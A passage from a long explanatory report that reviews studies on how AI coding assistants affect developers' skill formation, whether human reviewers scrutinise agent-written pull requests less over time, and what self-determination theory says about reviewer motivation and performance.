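| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The twelve people in the first three groups averaged about 33%. The twelve in the other three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as participants without AI, so the half of the AI group that kept thinking about the code seems to have lost nothing. However, the groups are tiny, and the stronger or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Similarly, the four who had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code took the longest and scored the lowest, but they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

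The experiment has other limits. It consisted of one session with a quiz immediately after, so it cannot show whether the gap would last or whether AI users would catch up after a few months on the job. Participants received a flat fee and had little reason to care about Trio once they had finished. The AI users had GPT-4o, now an old model, and only through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more because they require even less of the user, which seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

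Anthropic's summary describes the participants as "mostly junior", although most had been coding for at least seven years and only four of the 52 had been coding for three years or less. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Experienced developers can therefore fail to form review skills too. If a senior engineer's team adopts a new library and the engineer leaves all the code that uses it to an agent, they may review that code with little idea of how it tends to go wrong.

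### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found smaller losses or gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials that tested people without AI after they had used it. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Bastani and colleagues tested different kinds of mathematics help on about a thousand high-school students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and showed no clear loss on the exam.

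The obvious explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. Fan considers this likely but unproven, because the trials randomised access to AI or the kind of help it gave, and nobody can randomly assign how hard a person thinks.

Most of these studies were short, but Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relies on signs of it in users' practice records, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after a failure. After ChatGPT's release, users whose records showed these signs more strongly (by one standard deviation) improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

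Yao found no clear slowdown among users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI. This may be because the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to replace practice rather than support it. The elite entrants probably also differ in talent and ambition, which would make them a poor guide to how an average engineer will fare.

Yao also cites a chess study in which training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer takes the place of the opponent, so the player still has to find the moves, whereas a coding agent can do all of the programmer's work.

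Developers often say they learn from AI. In the Microsoft survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, some reported learning new skills, and 36.9% of the answers described work that had previously been out of reach or impractical. But an engineer can deliver working code in an unfamiliar field with an agent's help and still be unable to tell when that code is wrong.

### Why data on skilled users cannot show what learners lose

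Fan describes a general problem with the available data and calls it the stock-formation gap. "Stock" refers to people who already have a skill and use AI to apply it, while "formation" refers to people who are still acquiring one. The same person can belong to both groups, as when an experienced programmer learns Trio. AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, but most of these come from skilled users, and they reveal what people produced with AI. Learning is a change in what someone can do without it:

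change in skill = unaided ability after a period of AI use − unaided ability before it

Usage records contain neither of the quantities on the right.

Suppose a senior engineer and a new hire at the wholesaler each have an agent write part of the refund code. The senior engineer uses years of experience with invoices to check the rounding, while the new hire sees that the tests passed and approves the change. The company's records show only two merged pull requests that passed their tests, so they don't distinguish the two reviews, and collecting more such records would not help. Good results from today's senior engineers are also weak evidence about newcomers, because the seniors may still be relying on skills they built before AI, much as Bainbridge's operators relied on skills they built before automation.

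Surveys of working engineers have a similar weakness. Only 13% of the participants in Vella and Blincoe's study were juniors, and such surveys leave out people who have not yet found a job.

Fan cites one exception, an online learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students there spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them. Their results rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. The unsupervised results alone would have suggested that they were learning more. Fan claims only that current measurements could not detect AI eroding skills across the population, not that this is happening.

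### How juniors become seniors

Newcomers also need someone to give them work they can learn from. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in March 2026 in South Korea, where companies had sharply cut their hiring of junior software engineers. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work.

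The senior engineers said that they now used AI for small jobs they would once have passed to juniors, such as routine coding and first attempts at debugging. One startup founder had let many of his juniors go in the second half of 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever". These jobs had also served as training. Several of the seniors had learned their trade by doing such work and making mistakes, and one said that knowing how work should not be done is what makes someone a senior.

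A student who had seen only good examples described the same gap: "I don't know what not to do." Experienced reviewers may spot trouble partly by remembering earlier cases, as the comparison with fire commanders suggests, and people who learn from an agent's polished output will have few bad cases to remember.

Universities may not make up for the lost practice. One student tried to do assignments without AI but gave up when classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect marks. His grades, like the wholesaler's merge records, did not reflect differences in learning. He earned the same grade in two courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he had studied the material himself. In the other, he said, he had mainly got better at using GPT.

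The interviews give a plausible account of how the path from junior to senior could break down, but they do not measure anyone's skill. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own networks, and the eight juniors could describe university but not working life. Yu and Moon also acknowledge that the job market for juniors in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot fully explain the fall in hiring. One senior engineer at a large company said that juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things, now with help from AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at large firms may protect juniors from what happens at startups, although this one account is their only evidence.

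The startup founder said that his generation could judge AI's output because it had twenty years of experience, but that the next generation would not be in that position. "Therefore, we are fine," he said. He may well be right about himself, and a firm like his could stop training juniors without its reviews getting worse until its senior engineers began to leave.

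## Whether reviewers scrutinise AI-generated code less over time

Even a firm that keeps its senior engineers needs them to read changes closely. Agents give them reasons to read less closely, since most of the changes are fine and more arrive each month. Studies of whether scrutiny declines have reached conflicting results. Some research has found that reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents, but the same trend has appeared in projects that don't use agents. Researchers have also found people reviewing a growing share of agents' changes, and reviews taking longer and drawing more comments. Some of these results conflict only because the studies measured different things, but none measured the share of faults that reviewers caught.

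### Habituation, justified trust and overload

Reviewers might look less closely at agents' code for at least three reasons. One is habituation. A reviewer who has opened fifty harmless changes in a row stops expecting trouble and skims the next one, whether or not it is safe. Another is justified trust, where the agent makes fewer mistakes and the reviewer sensibly spends the effort elsewhere. A third is overload, where the reviewer would like to read every change properly but has too many.

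All three raise approvals, so the approval rate is a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and reviewers catch half the faults and approve everything else. They approve 950 changes and let 50 faults through. If they become less careful and catch only 40% of the faults, they approve 960 changes and let 60 faults through. If the agents also improve, so that only 50 changes are faulty, reviewers who still catch 40% approve 980 changes and let 30 faults through, which is the highest approval rate of the three cases and the fewest faults reaching users.

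Other evidence could help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Scrutiny of agents' code falls with | Scrutiny of people's code | Faults released per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The number of agents' changes a person has reviewed | Changes little | Rise, if the code stays the same |
| Justified trust | Improvement in the agents' code | Changes little | Stay level or fall |
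| Overload | The number of changes waiting for each reviewer | Falls too | Rise, if the code stays the same |

A drop in scrutiny caused by overload should reverse once the review queue clears, while one caused by habituation should persist even in a quiet week. If the cause is justified trust, reviewers should relax only about the agents and kinds of change that have proved reliable, and should check more closely after a bad failure. All three causes may affect the same reviewer at once, and lost motivation could look much like habituation.

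### Reviewers who approved more as they went on

The most direct evidence of a decline comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub repositories. The study followed the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

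The researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which a reviewer attaches to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and reviewers also wrote fewer words. Approvals rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. By that comparison, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

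The approval rates look low because GitHub also lets reviewers comment without giving a verdict. These comment-only reviews fell from about 61% of all reviews in the first tenth to 52% in the last. Most of the extra approvals therefore replaced comment-only reviews, and the rest replaced requests for changes. Reviewers who became more willing to give a verdict did not necessarily become less careful.

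Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so by that measure the changes did not become easier to review. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against a general shift affecting everyone at once. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer in the study wrote only 17 reviews, so it is hard to separate the two effects with much confidence.

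The study also covered reviews of people's code in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates, so this is decent evidence that the rise had a cause specific to agents. The comparison doesn't rule out that agents took over the easier jobs, leaving people to submit the changes that reviewers were more likely to question.

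Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more code while inspecting it as thoroughly as before.

The study's finding that reviewers approved more and commented less over time is weak evidence that they scrutinised the code less. A comment usually records something the reviewer noticed, and a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to say about it. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. The agents did receive updates during 2025, but the study has no measure of code quality. Its authors accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

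Waiting times also suggest some overload. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes spent longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them, but they could not observe reading time.

Reviewers do not necessarily become less thorough with experience. *How Does Code Reviewing Feedback Evolve?* covers 248,695 review comments from a Dell EMC project, all written before coding agents, and found that feedback became more technical and more specific to its context as reviewers gained experience. This finding is about the content of comments rather than their number, so it does not directly contradict the fall in comments on agents' code, but it makes that fall harder to attribute to experience alone.

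### Comparing with projects that do not use agents

Reviewing habits might have changed in 2025 even without agents. Difference-in-differences is a way of allowing for this. Researchers measure how much something changed in a group that adopted a technology, then subtract how much it changed over the same period in a group that did not:

estimated effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

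In an invented example, comments per review fall from 1.0 to 0.7 in projects that start using agents, and from 1.2 to 0.95 in projects that don't. The first fall is 0.30 and the second is 0.25, so the method attributes only the difference of 0.05 to agents. The two groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that their comment rates would have moved in parallel if nobody had adopted agents. Researchers can make this assumption plausible, but they can never observe whether it holds.

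*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares 669 developers in 103 repositories, before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, and Awan concludes that the decline reflects wider changes in software development. Developers who worked alongside agents wrote no less code and tested slightly more. Their pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%, although agents may have written some of that text.

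Awan drew on AIDev, as Yu and colleagues did, but made a different comparison, which may explain why their findings disagree. Yu and colleagues followed only reviews of agents' changes. Awan compared developers' reviewing before and after agents arrived, and the earlier reviews must have been of people's code. If agents' changes were a small part of what these developers reviewed afterwards, a sharp fall in scrutiny of those changes would barely affect Awan's average.

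The comparison group may also have been exposed to AI. A repository with no visible agent activity can still contain code that people wrote with AI help, and its reviewers may have got used to AI in their day jobs. If AI made reviewers everywhere less careful, subtracting the comparison group's results would remove the effect researchers were looking for.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to study developers at a software company who adopted AI tools at different times. From the middle of 2025, AI reviewers checked 82% of the company's pull requests, whether or not the person submitting the change used AI that month. Because this affected both adopters and non-adopters, comparing the two groups could not show how AI reviewers changed human review.

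Awan's result is still a strong reason not to blame agents for every decline in review. Anyone who had looked only at the repositories with agents would have seen reviews get thinner after the agents arrived and concluded that the agents were the cause.

### Whether anyone looks, and who counts

Yu and colleagues' data excluded changes that teams merged without review. Agarwal and colleagues counted such changes in the GitHub analysis that led them to turn to practitioners' writing for a theory. They collected the full histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public repositories that contained pull requests from both agents and people.

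In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the share for people's changes, which stayed at about 14% throughout. The share of repositories that merged every agent change unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13%. The median time to merge agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, though people's changes still took around eight hours.

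Agarwal and colleagues present this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both could be right. People may review more of the agents' changes while saying less in each review, and the total amount of checking can still grow. For example, if the share of changes with a review rose from 50% to 88% while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, comments per merged change would rise from about 0.5 to 0.7. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different samples and mostly different months.

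Projects also seemed to skip some reviews deliberately. Those that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does), but only 25% of their bug fixes. This is consistent with justified trust, or at least with an attempt to focus review where mistakes would do the most harm.

Human review is hard to define when an agent writes the code, because the same person often requests the change, reads the result and merges it. That person could be called the reviewer, since they did not write the code, or equally the author, since they asked for the change and are responsible for it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged changes by who took part in the discussion, averaging across projects and over the whole period.

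| People in the discussion | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is higher than the 12% and 14% above because it gives small projects the same weight as large ones and includes the early months.)

If the person who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's changes. If that person counts as the author, only 25.4% of agents' changes had one, about half the rate for people's changes.

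Which definition is better depends on the kind of fault. The person who invoked the agent can spot a careless mistake in the code as well as anyone, since they are reading it for the first time, but they are likely to miss what their own request left out. At the wholesaler, someone who asked for 19% tax without thinking about rounding would probably not think about it when reading the new code either.

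It is also unclear how much of this activity is review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Duma and colleagues, who found that people involved in agents' pull requests were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. Someone who comments "now add the tests" may not have read any of the code. Reviews can also go unrecorded on GitHub, for example when someone reads the whole change on their own computer before merging it.

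So the fall in unreviewed merges is good news about whether anybody looked at the code, but it doesn't show how carefully they looked. Half of the agents' changes in the sample received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. The sample is also limited to public repositories that use agents. The researchers identified agents' work by signs such as account and branch names, which miss AI-generated code that a person submits as their own.

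### Longer reviews inside companies

The evidence from companies points to more scrutiny on average. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They used staggered difference-in-differences, in which a firm that adopts agents in September can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in March. The method assumes that, without agents, early adopters would have followed the same trend as late ones. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth.

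After firms adopted agents, their engineers submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Finished work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton attribute this to a bottleneck in review.

A November 2026 update to the paper used data up to August from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that, in the updated results, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% after adoption. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, but the active part of the review also took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Firms appear to have moved labour from coding to review, with an estimated 43.4% more going into review and 22.7% less into coding. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams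 were rubber-stamping agents' code, but withdrew the claim after reading the update.

These results don't fit well with the idea that reviewers generally became habituated, but they don't show that reviewers became more careful either. If agents' code had more faults, or came in larger changes, reviewers who were exactly as careful as before would comment more and ask for more revisions. The open-source data have the opposite problem, because better code could explain fewer comments. The published effects are also averages over the period after adoption, so they could show an increase even if reviewers were wary of agents at first and relaxed a year later. Woodruff adds that firms which pay for software to analyse their engineering are presumably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are not a close measure of production outages.

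One study examined a firm where human review declined. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%.

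Individual reviewers appear to have been overloaded. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month, both before and after the surge. Only approvals without comment increased, roughly doubling. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of attention and approved the extra changes without comment.

Reviewers were no easier on AI-generated code than on other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. If reviewers had become habituated to AI-generated code specifically, they would probably have commented on it less. However, the labelled changes might have been more complicated in ways the comparison missed.

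The reduced review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people would have caught. But these measures are coarse and cover a short period, and He and colleagues say only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

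The company had the same surge of code as the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, but it sent much of the extra work to AI reviewers, while the average firm in their updated data put more labour into review. This suggests that overload depends a good deal on how managers handle the review queue. Managers can't always relieve the overload by assigning whoever is free, because 82.8% of reviews in the updated data came from someone who already knew the code. If firms had picked reviewers at random, the figure would have been 17.2%.

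Many other firms are under the same pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has a commercial interest in the finding about review capacity.

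### What approvals and comments can measure

Comments are the most common measure of scrutiny, but most are not about faults. DX's *what are code reviews even for* cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. The rest might deal with naming, design alternatives or questions about how something works. If comments on agents' code split similarly, the 22% fall that Yu and colleagues found could be entirely in remarks about style, with no fewer faults caught, or it could include the few comments that mattered most.

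Review bots produced about half of all comment events at the company that He and colleagues studied. The researchers removed these before counting, but a study that included them could report rising scrutiny even if human reviewers were commenting less.

Review time is an equally ambiguous measure of scrutiny. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares groups of projects that adopted AI at different speeds. In two of the three groups, review time per thousand lines of code fell by 2.5 and 4.5 days from the period before language models to the period of agents. The paper calls these reviews more efficient, but review time would also fall if reviewers were skimming. In the remaining group, reviews did not get significantly faster, but "review smells", or signs of poor reviewing practice, became more common.

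Given these measures, the four main bodies of data support fairly modest conclusions. Some open-source reviewers became more approving of agents' code during 2025 and wrote fewer comments on it. Teams on GitHub have mostly stopped merging agents' work without any human involvement, though often the only person involved is the one who asked for the change. The average company in a large sample spends more time on review than it did before agents. There is no good evidence that agents have caused a general decline in scrutiny, but the data are too coarse to rule out a decline among particular reviewers or teams. The open-source reviews that show the clearest change date from 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

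No one can yet say how much of the drift was habituation and how much was justified trust. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, which may well help if reviewers have stopped paying attention. But if they have correctly learned which changes are safe, rotation would replace people who know the code with people who don't.

To settle this question, researchers would have to know which changes were faulty. They could plant faults of similar difficulty, as in a test for lost skill, but hide them among an agent's real changes and compare how many a reviewer catches in the first month and in the twelfth. If the catch rate fell, they could ask reviewers to look again at the changes they had wrongly approved, with plenty of time and a warning that something was wrong. This would show roughly how many of the missed faults the reviewers could have found.

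## Self-determination theory and its record of predicting performance

Reviewers might read less closely because of habituation or overload, or because they have stopped caring about the work. Some presumably stop caring once agents do most of it, and self-determination theory might help to explain why. Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-determination theory in the workplace*, found 1,192 articles that applied the theory to work between 1989 and 2024. Over that time, the theory has predicted how people feel about their jobs better than how well they do them.

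### Three needs, met or thwarted

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, argue that everyone is born with needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, whether or not they consciously value them. They compare psychological needs to a plant's need for water. People do well where they can meet a need and badly where they cannot, and researchers use this effect to identify needs. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. A desire for power does not count as a need, because many people live healthy lives without it.

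In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly, and employees can have it while working with others or following instructions. *A Review of Self-Determination Theory's Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (Van den Broeck, Ferris and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee to do a task over lunch. An employee who willingly agrees has autonomy, while one who would rather go out but feels forced to stay does not. By the same reasoning, a firm can require a review of every change without thwarting its reviewers' autonomy, provided they accept the reason for the rule.

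The theory also distinguishes need satisfaction from need frustration, in which someone or something thwarts the need. A reviewer who works alone all week gets little relatedness, but teammates who sneer at a reviewer's every comment frustrate the need for it. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan describe newer questionnaires that measure satisfaction, frustration and non-fulfilment separately.

According to Deci and Ryan, people with a thwarted psychological need often adapt in ways that make them less likely to meet it, such as withdrawing or acting helpless, whereas hungry people look harder for food. If managers keep overruling a reviewer's requests for changes, the reviewer might stop making them.

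### From pressure to interest

The theory grew out of experiments on rewards. In the early 1970s, Deci found that people he had paid to do something interesting did less of it afterwards than before he offered the money. Other researchers found that threats, surveillance, evaluation and deadlines also reduced people's interest, while choice increased it. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies and concluded that tangible rewards generally had this effect when they depended on doing the task. Two behaviourists, Eisenberger and Cameron, had concluded from their own meta-analysis that the effect was largely a myth. Deci and Ryan call that analysis "fatally flawed" but acknowledge that the effect remains controversial. The effect applies to activities that people already find interesting, so a bonus is unlikely to reduce motivation for code reviews that people would not have enjoyed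 anyway.

Deci and Ryan distinguish several kinds of motivation for work that people do not do for fun, based on how far a person has adopted the reason for doing it as their own. At the wholesaler from the earlier example, different reviewers might give these reasons for how they read a change to the billing program.

| Kind of motivation | Invented reviewer's reason |
|---|---|
| None (amotivation) | Sees no point in the review and skims it |
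| External regulation | Expects a reprimand for careless reviews |
| Introjected regulation | Would feel ashamed of letting a mistake through |
| Identified regulation | Believes that customers should get correct invoices |
| Integrated regulation | Regards careful work as part of who they are |
| Intrinsic motivation | Enjoys working out what the code does |

External and introjected regulation make up controlled motivation, and the last three rows make up autonomous motivation. A person can have several of these reasons at once. Researchers have had trouble separating integrated regulation from identified regulation and intrinsic motivation in questionnaires, and most work surveys leave it out.

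All the reasons except the first could get a change read properly today, but Deci and Ryan predict that they differ in how long the careful reading lasts. Behaviour that depends on outside pressure should fade when the pressure does. Guilt should sustain it for longer, though not reliably, and values that people endorse should sustain it best. The difference may be hard to see from outside. In a study by Ryan and Connell, schoolchildren who acted more from guilt or from endorsed values said they tried harder, and their parents rated them as more motivated for school work. But guilt was also associated with anxiety and with coping badly after a failure, while endorsed values were associated with enjoying school.

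### Measuring the needs

Researchers usually measure the needs by having employees rate how far statements apply to them. In the newer of the two main work questionnaires, one autonomy item is about whether people's tasks match what they really want to do. A competence item is about whether they feel competent at their job, and a relatedness item is about whether they feel part of a group at work. The competence item measures felt competence, so a reviewer who regularly misses rounding errors could honestly give it the top score.

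The older questionnaire, which more studies have used, mixes the needs with their causes and effects. One item is about whether employees have a lot of say in how their job gets done, which might satisfy the need for autonomy. Another is about whether they enjoy the challenge of their work, which is a likely result of satisfied needs. If enjoyment counts as part of a need, finding that people with satisfied needs enjoy their work shows little, because enjoyment is already included in the measure of need satisfaction.

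Another objection is that the three scores may all measure one thing, such as liking one's job. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. In a 2016 review of 99 studies with 119 separate samples, Van den Broeck and colleagues found that autonomy correlated at 0.61 with relatedness and at 0.57 with competence, and competence correlated at 0.45 with relatedness. They argue that two measures would need to correlate above about 0.70 before researchers could treat them as interchangeable. With the newer questionnaire the correlations were lower, at 0.56, 0.41 and 0.30, and each need usually helped to predict outcomes even after allowing for the other two. This is good evidence that competence is a separate need, but weaker evidence that autonomy and relatedness are.

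### From conditions at work to performance

According to the theory, good working conditions satisfy people's needs, which makes their motivation more autonomous, and autonomous motivation leads them to work harder, persist longer and do better work. The 2016 review has figures for several of these links.

The first link, between working conditions and need satisfaction, looks strong. Employees whose managers supported their autonomy reported feeling much more autonomous (a correlation of 0.65), and those who faced conflicting demands reported feeling much less so (−0.64). Social support correlated with relatedness (0.54). Workload had only a weak negative correlation with autonomy (−0.19) and weaker ones with the other two needs. A reviewer with too many pull requests may therefore still have these needs met, and a manager might have to address overload and unmet needs separately.

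The three needs are also strongly linked to the autonomous forms of motivation. Together they explained 42% of the differences between people in intrinsic motivation and 19% of those in identified regulation. They explained only 1% of the differences in external regulation and in introjected regulation, where people work from pressure or guilt.

The relationships with what people do at work are weaker.

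| Outcome | Samples | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Differences explained by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 34 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 50% |
| Work engagement | 50 or 51 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 43% |
| Proactive performance | 23 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Task performance | 21 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 17% |
| Effort | 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Absenteeism | 16 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 2% |

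Work engagement here measures well-being in the job as a whole, which is broader than a reviewer's engagement in one review. The correlations are adjusted upward to account for imperfect questionnaires. Without this adjustment, the correlation between competence and task performance is 0.33 instead of 0.40.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that about 63% of people with above-average felt competence also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of this size is useful for predicting the average of a large group, but predictions about an individual reviewer would often be wrong. Effort is the outcome closest to careful inspection, and its figures come from only three samples with fewer than 1,200 people in total.

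The same review gives enough figures for a rough estimate of how much a manager's support for autonomy might matter to performance. Suppose that it works only through the three needs. For each need, one multiplies its correlation with the manager's support by the weight it has in predicting task performance when the other two stay constant. Taking autonomy, competence and relatedness in turn:

implied correlation = (0.65 × 0.05) + (0.38 × 0.34) + (0.39 × 0.08) ≈ 0.19

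A correlation of 0.19 would account for about 4% of the differences in performance. The real figure could be higher if support also affects performance in other ways, or lower if some of the correlations are not causal.

Felt competence accounts for two thirds of the estimate, and it is also the need whose correlation with performance has the most obvious alternative explanation. People who are good at their jobs have reason to feel competent, so the correlation may largely reflect skill. A reviewer's competence score would then partly measure the ability to recognise faults, and a researcher who treated the score as a measure of motivation would attribute the effect of that ability to closer inspection.

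### Interest, values and the quality of work

Another meta-analysis, *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021), combined 124 samples to examine the kinds of motivation directly. Together, they explained 1% of the differences in absenteeism and 40% of the differences in work engagement, with other outcomes in between. Intrinsic motivation was the best predictor of most outcomes, including job satisfaction and burnout, but identified regulation was a better predictor of performance. People who thought their work was important tended to perform better than their enjoyment of it alone would predict.

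This counts slightly against the simplest version of the theory, in which results improve steadily as motivation moves from external pressure to interest. It is also encouraging for code review, which many people find tedious but may still consider worth doing.

Outside pressure was the weakest predictor overall. Its relationship with performance was positive but so small that Gagné and colleagues call it negligible, and outside pressure was also associated with more distress and burnout. Motivation from guilt and pride was associated with better performance but also with distress. Studies that combine pressure and guilt into a single score for controlled motivation can therefore hide a real effect of guilt, and Van den Broeck and colleagues advise against combining them. Having no motivation was associated with worse performance than having only outside pressure.

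Most of these results don't separate the quantity of work from its quality, but a reviewer can get through many changes without reading any of them well. According to Newcastle University's overview, the theory holds that the amount of motivation predicts how much people do, while the kind of motivation predicts how well they do it and how long they keep it up. A 2014 meta-analysis by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford supports the claim about quality. It found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of performance, while incentives better predicted its quantity. This suggests that a bonus for each completed review would be more likely to increase the number of reviews than to improve them.

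In some of the experiments that Deci and Ryan describe, rewards and evaluation made people less creative, worse at solving complex problems and less likely to think deeply about what they read. Students with more autonomous reasons for reading a text also understood its ideas better. Finding a fault in unfamiliar code is probably more like these tasks than like work whose output is easy to count. However, the 2021 meta-analysis treats the difference between quality and quantity as unsettled and calls for studies that measure the quantity, quality and duration of performance separately, preferably with objective ratings.

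### Self-report, causation and culture

The theory best predicts outcomes such as job satisfaction, which people report themselves, often in the same survey that asks about their needs. Someone in a good mood may rate everything highly, and someone who wants to seem consistent may match one answer to another. Either tendency would produce a correlation even if needs had no effect. The theory's weak results for absenteeism are consistent with this explanation, although people also miss work for reasons that have little to do with motivation, such as illness.

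One reply is to measure something other than questionnaire answers. Howard and colleagues introduce a set of studies that did this. One measured athletes' heart rates under supportive and controlling coaches, and another measured brain activity during experiences of autonomy. In a third, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, frustrating people's need for competence reduced their engagement, but their brain responses to feedback did not always match what they said they felt. These studies are good evidence that the needs are more than an artifact of how people answer surveys. They do not establish that people with satisfied needs do better work, which would take objective measures of the work.

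The surveys also don't establish the direction of cause and effect. A reviewer who catches a serious fault may be thanked for it and then feel more competent and more connected to the team. The 2021 meta-analysis excluded experiments and interventions, so it cannot rule this out. Laboratory studies are more helpful because researchers control the rewards and feedback. In these studies, positive feedback increased people's interest in a task only if they felt responsible for doing well. If the same is true of code review, praise for a clean release would do little to increase a reviewer's interest in the work when the reviewer believes the agent deserves the credit.

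Gagné and colleagues also cite meta-analyses in which programmes to support people's needs improved their motivation and other outcomes. These results are the best answer to the objection about causation, although some steps may not happen as the theory describes. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers rarely studied needs and kinds of motivation together, so few could have followed the whole chain from working conditions to performance. They have studied the two together more often since 2020, but Gagné and colleagues see signs of stagnation in the most recent work, which has grown in volume but changed little in structure.

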